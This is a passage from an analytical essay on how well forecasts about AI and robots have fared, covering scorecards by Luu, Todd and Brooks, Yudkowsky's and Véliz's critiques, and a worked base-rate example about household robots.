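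Novak says little about whether output could grow like that. He wrote in August that robots will not deliver "a world of abundance where everyone gets to sit at home and do nothing", which combines a claim about how much robots could produce with a claim about whether everyone could stay at home. His evidence about Medicare and food aid is relevant only to the second claim.

### Machine feelings and human survival

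In *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (October 2026), Novak argued that AI cannot feel pain, even if it tells people otherwise, and that machines do not have souls. He was responding to Musk, who had approved when Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, forbade users to be repeatedly cruel to its models. Musk wrote that cruelty to something that "believes it is experiencing pain" is wrong. Novak compared abusing a chatbot to swearing at a television, which can harm the person who does it all day but not the television.

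He asserted this more than he argued for it. A television can't hear or answer, while a chatbot responds to what the user writes, so the comparison holds only if that difference doesn't matter. He may be right, but an old prediction can't show whether a machine has experiences. Novak was more receptive to a practical reason for the rule. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, doubts the models are conscious but thinks future models may learn from abusive conversations. He therefore thinks people who want "safe and aligned models" should want them to train on good conversations. Novak said this logic "seems solid".

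In the same article, Novak claimed that many technology leaders do not care whether humanity survives. He cited Musk's description of humanity as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control). He also cited the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when the columnist Ross Douthat asked whether he wanted the human race to endure. Two examples are weak evidence for a claim about many leaders, and what those leaders want does not establish how likely AI is to cause human extinction. News searches found no article in which Novak estimates that risk or says how governments should regulate AI. They also found nothing by him on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, beyond his brief approval of Levie's reasoning. His doubts about Musk's robots are not evidence of his views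 on these questions.

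## What scored forecasts show, and the case against arguing from past failures

Novak told The Verge in 2012 that he knew of no evidence that forecasters had improved. Testing this requires collecting forecasts without first checking how they turned out, then scoring them all by the same rule. Novak's remark that no prediction is ever fully "correct" cannot serve as that rule, but several people have since scored technology forecasts using more practical ones. Their results support his distrust of confident futurists, but most of the errors in recent AI forecasts underestimated progress, which he would not have expected.

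### Futurists and a sceptic

The programmer Dan Luu scored well-known futurists in 2022. Luu took the names from a Wikipedia list, to avoid picking people already known to be wrong, and searched their old books and interviews for predictions whose dates had passed. Among those with enough clear predictions to score, the business writer Patrick Dixon did best, with 10% right. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% in the part of his 1997 book that Luu read. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% on a list of predictions that admirers had scored at 86%.

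Luu recalled in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) that the futurists' reasoning was as poor as their results. Many applied one big idea, often that exponential growth would continue, to fields they knew only superficially. Dixon saw in 1998 that telephone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have a great many by 2005. He was right about the price but misjudged what people would do, the kind of mistake Novak had described to The Verge.

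These scores are low partly because Luu marked strictly. The programmer Steve Yegge got about 50% for nine predictions he made in 2004, but Luu thought he would get seven or eight out of nine if predictions only had to be roughly right about the direction. The futurists would also score higher under that standard, since some of what they predicted did happen, but much later. Luu also chose Yegge from memory as someone who had predicted well, so the contrast between him and the futurists is weaker evidence than the futurists' own scores.

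In 2026 Luu reviewed predictions by the writer Ed Zitron, the AI sceptic Luu had seen people cite most. Luu got a list of them from ChatGPT, read the original posts, and dropped any claim that was untestable or almost certain to come true, such as one that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Zitron had said in November 2024 that Meta was dying and that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. In 2025 revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft, and all three grew faster in the first half of 2026. Zitron had also said that somebody at Google should lose their job for forecasting 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot, which went on to reach 750 million.

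A list from a chatbot may over-represent a writer's most quoted claims, and Luu, who marked the predictions alone, thought the review almost certainly contained errors. But the misses are too large to depend on fine judgements. Luu found Zitron's reasoning about as good as the average futurist's and compared him with Kurzweil. Both replaced failed predictions with similar ones, Kurzweil that progress would be extremely fast and Zitron that it would stop. The biologist Paul Ehrlich did the same with famine and collapse. In 1971 he said he would bet at even money that England would not exist in 2000. In his articles on AI and robots, Novak has mainly distrusted forecasts from people with something to sell.

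### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. According to Todd, a person who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

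Todd's own forecasts were among the misses. FrontierMath is a test of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the forecasting panel he had joined, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

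He gives two reasons for these errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. When a score rises from 2% to 4%, a forecaster may expect two more points each time and predict 6%, 8% and 10%. If the score is doubling, the next three results are 8%, 16% and 32%.

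Professional researchers made a larger error about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

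These results support Novak's low opinion of expert forecasting, but they undermine the usual conclusion that readers should discount what experts and companies promise. The experts predicted too little progress, and the company leaders, who had the strongest motive to exaggerate, came closest. However, most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Novak's "more of the same" was a bad forecast of what AI could do, but so far it has been a good one for the economy as a whole.

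Eighteen months is a short time, and the misses are less independent than they look. When models improve quickly, their scores on most tests rise together, so ten underestimates may reflect a single mistake. Todd also chose which forecasts to revisit, and only five of his own were formal. Three of those fell within the range he had given, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. One period of fast progress cannot show who forecasts well in general, because a person who always predicts fast progress will look good in it. A fair ranking of the groups would also require results from a slow period. The forecasts that matter most to Novak's readers, about work and income in the 2030s, are not yet due.

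Some forecasters did expect too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI advancing to superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. Todd's estimate is 70 to 90%. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of software repairs by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. In a separate survey, forecasters predicted 88% on the same test by the end of that year, and the result was 81%. But revenue grew slightly faster than the scenario predicted.

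Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging the results by category, which they considered the better measure. When they averaged the individual predictions, they got 75%. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 104% of the pace in their model but 66% of the pace on the graph they had published. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

Company leaders did much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that records what it calls the "loudest" predictions and grades them by their deadlines. By mid-August it had settled five of its 12 forecasts, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A forecast that comes true six months late counts as a failure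 on the site, whereas Todd treats it as nearly right. Loud forecasts are probably also bolder than most. Five forecasts is also a very small sample, since a forecaster who is right half the time would get no more than one out of five correct about 19% of the time.

### Robots and driverless taxis

Forecasts about machines that move around in the world have fared differently. Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached about driverless cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and he has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, though he thinks many of his readers in 2018 found him very pessimistic.

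Later in the year, Brooks gave more examples in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He recalled that some people took great offence when he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He had also predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. By his account, nobody has yet built a robot that reliably does even one of these tasks.

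Brooks's scoring favors pessimistic predictions. Many of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and these count as right even if it never happens. He now calls his predictions about people on Mars wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark them as "not wrong". He also predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose their own stops in a major American city before 2032, but Waymo appears to offer such a service already. Brooks does not count it as truly driverless because staff can give the cars instructions remotely, though passengers might disagree, since nobody sits in the front seat.

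He also failed to foresee some successes, such as the Falcon 9 rocket's growth from 46 total flights when he made his predictions to 582 eight years later. He predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, but he had no idea that it would be large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

Brooks argues that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the economy move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming one speed for all. This would explain how he and Todd can both be right. A company can raise a model's mathematics score by training a better model. To put robots in homes, it also has to build reliable hands, run factories, meet safety rules and persuade people to buy. Brooks predicts that the hands of robots in everyday use will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands after 2036. He has a commercial interest here,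 since another of his companies makes warehouse robots that are not humanoid. But his record is more relevant to Musk's Optimus than a mathematics test is, and it mostly supports Novak.

### When analogy misses real change

The critics discussed here object to arguing from past failures, as Novak often does, but they are not replying to him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, made the objection in 2017 with two stories about inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

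Yudkowsky's explanation is that people judge how far off an invention is by whether they can see how to build it with the tools they have. An inventor who can't see how to build something feels much the same two years before the breakthrough as fifty years before. People outside the leading group know even less, and the tools keep improving. So when experts see no way to build something, that is weak evidence that it is far off. It is also not evidence that the invention is close, and Yudkowsky accepted that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right.

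Yudkowsky's two stories suffer from the same selection effect as Novak's clippings, because people remember the inventors who were spectacularly wrong. They show that a well-informed pessimist can be badly mistaken, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky also proposed a more useful test. At a conference, he asked a panel of AI experts, who mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers, including a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. A sceptic who is sure about the next thirty years should be able to make predictions about the next two. Brooks's list of predictions with dates meets this challenge. Novak leaves open what humanoid robots will eventually do, which is prudent but means nobody can check whether he is wrong.

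Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2026 for extrapolating trends and against dismissing a forecast because it sounds like science fiction. The second point is sound. Video calls appeared in science fiction for decades, and that did not make them any less likely. Extrapolation has a worse record, since most of Luu's futurists relied on it. In 2001 Kurzweil extrapolated the rise in life expectancy and concluded that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year. A careful forecaster also asks what keeps a trend going. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that if AI continued at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

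Whether a trend will continue is partly a historical question. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes between "transformationalists" and "skeptics" over whether AI will transform society rest less on technical facts than on different views of how technology has changed in the past. The two sides disagree about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows in the long run. Kurzweil, for example, accepts that every individual technology eventually levels off, but believes that overall growth never slows because a new technology always takes over. Measurements of today's AI cannot confirm that this will always happen.

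Confidence like Kurzweil's is also much older than computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal production doubled and derived from it a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". Fisher and Severini demand a strong argument from people who call a transformation inevitable rather than likely, and Adams's prediction is a good reason to do so. Musk's statement that no analogy fits the coming change is a claim about history, and he needs to argue for it as much as Novak needs to argue for his comparisons.

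However, facts can settle more of this dispute than Fisher and Severini suggest. In early 2025 forecasters disagreed about the path of technology, namely whether the recent acceleration in AI would last. By the autumn of 2026, test scores showed that it had lasted for those 18 months. A sceptic can still argue that the trend will level off later.

### Who gains from a prediction

In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Carissa Véliz (2026) defends distrust on other grounds. She was responding to alarming statements by technology executives, including predictions that AI has a more than 10% chance of destroying humanity by 2030. She tells readers to ask who is making a prediction, who benefits if people believe it, and whether the figure comes from data or "out of thin air". In her view, an executive who calls his product the most important in history is selling it, and one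 who calls it terrifying may be asking for the power to control it.

Novak asks the same question about Musk, and the answer helps in deciding how closely to check a claim. But in Todd's comparison the people with most to gain were the most accurate, and whether someone who warns of extinction owns shares has no bearing on how likely it is. The question also applies to sceptics. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski's observation that strong positions attract a following and that nobody gets invited onto television to say there is "some merit but also some hype to AI".

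Véliz's more original point is that predictions can change what happens. If people believe that a product is inevitable, they buy it, employers plan around it, and their belief helps make it true. She calls many predictions veiled orders and notes that smart glasses have already failed once because the public did not want them. This is a reason to resist some predictions, but it also makes them harder to dismiss. If powerful companies can bring about what they predict, their predictions deserve more belief than other people's, at least where the outcome depends on what they build and what customers accept. Their power helps them less with engineering problems. Musk has had every opportunity to make his robot forecasts come true, but he still missed the target of about 10,000 robots for 2025.

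### Combining history with new evidence

A base rate is the share of past claims of a given kind that came true, and it gives a starting estimate for the next one. With a little arithmetic, a reader can combine it with evidence about the new claim, so that the final estimate reflects both the archive and the latest demonstration.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five past promises about household robots came true on time. Judged by that record alone, a new promise has a 20% chance of being kept, or odds of 1 to 4. Now suppose that the robot passes an independent test in fifty ordinary homes, and that this result is ten times as likely if the promise will be kept as if it won't. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 10 to 4, or about 71%, so one strong piece of evidence can make a promise more likely than not to be kept even when most earlier ones were broken.

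Weak evidence changes the estimate much less. A company can stage a video of a remotely operated robot almost as easily whether or not the robot will ever work on its own, so the multiplier is close to one and the estimate stays near 20%. Bad news lowers the estimate. If a company is half as likely to miss a production target when it will keep its promise as when it won't, a missed target lowers the odds to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%.

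Two of the inputs are open to dispute. The first is which kind of past promise to count. Promises about home robots have a poor record, while recent promises about AI's test scores have a good one, and Optimus depends on both hardware and software. If only one promise in fifty had come true, the same successful test would raise the estimate to just 17%. The second is whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Two independent results, each ten times likelier if the promise is true, would raise the original 20% to 96%, but if the second result merely repeats the first, the estimate stays at 71%.

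The successful test should barely change anyone's estimate of whether Musk's universal high income will arrive, because the test was about equally likely to succeed whether or not a future Congress votes to pay it.
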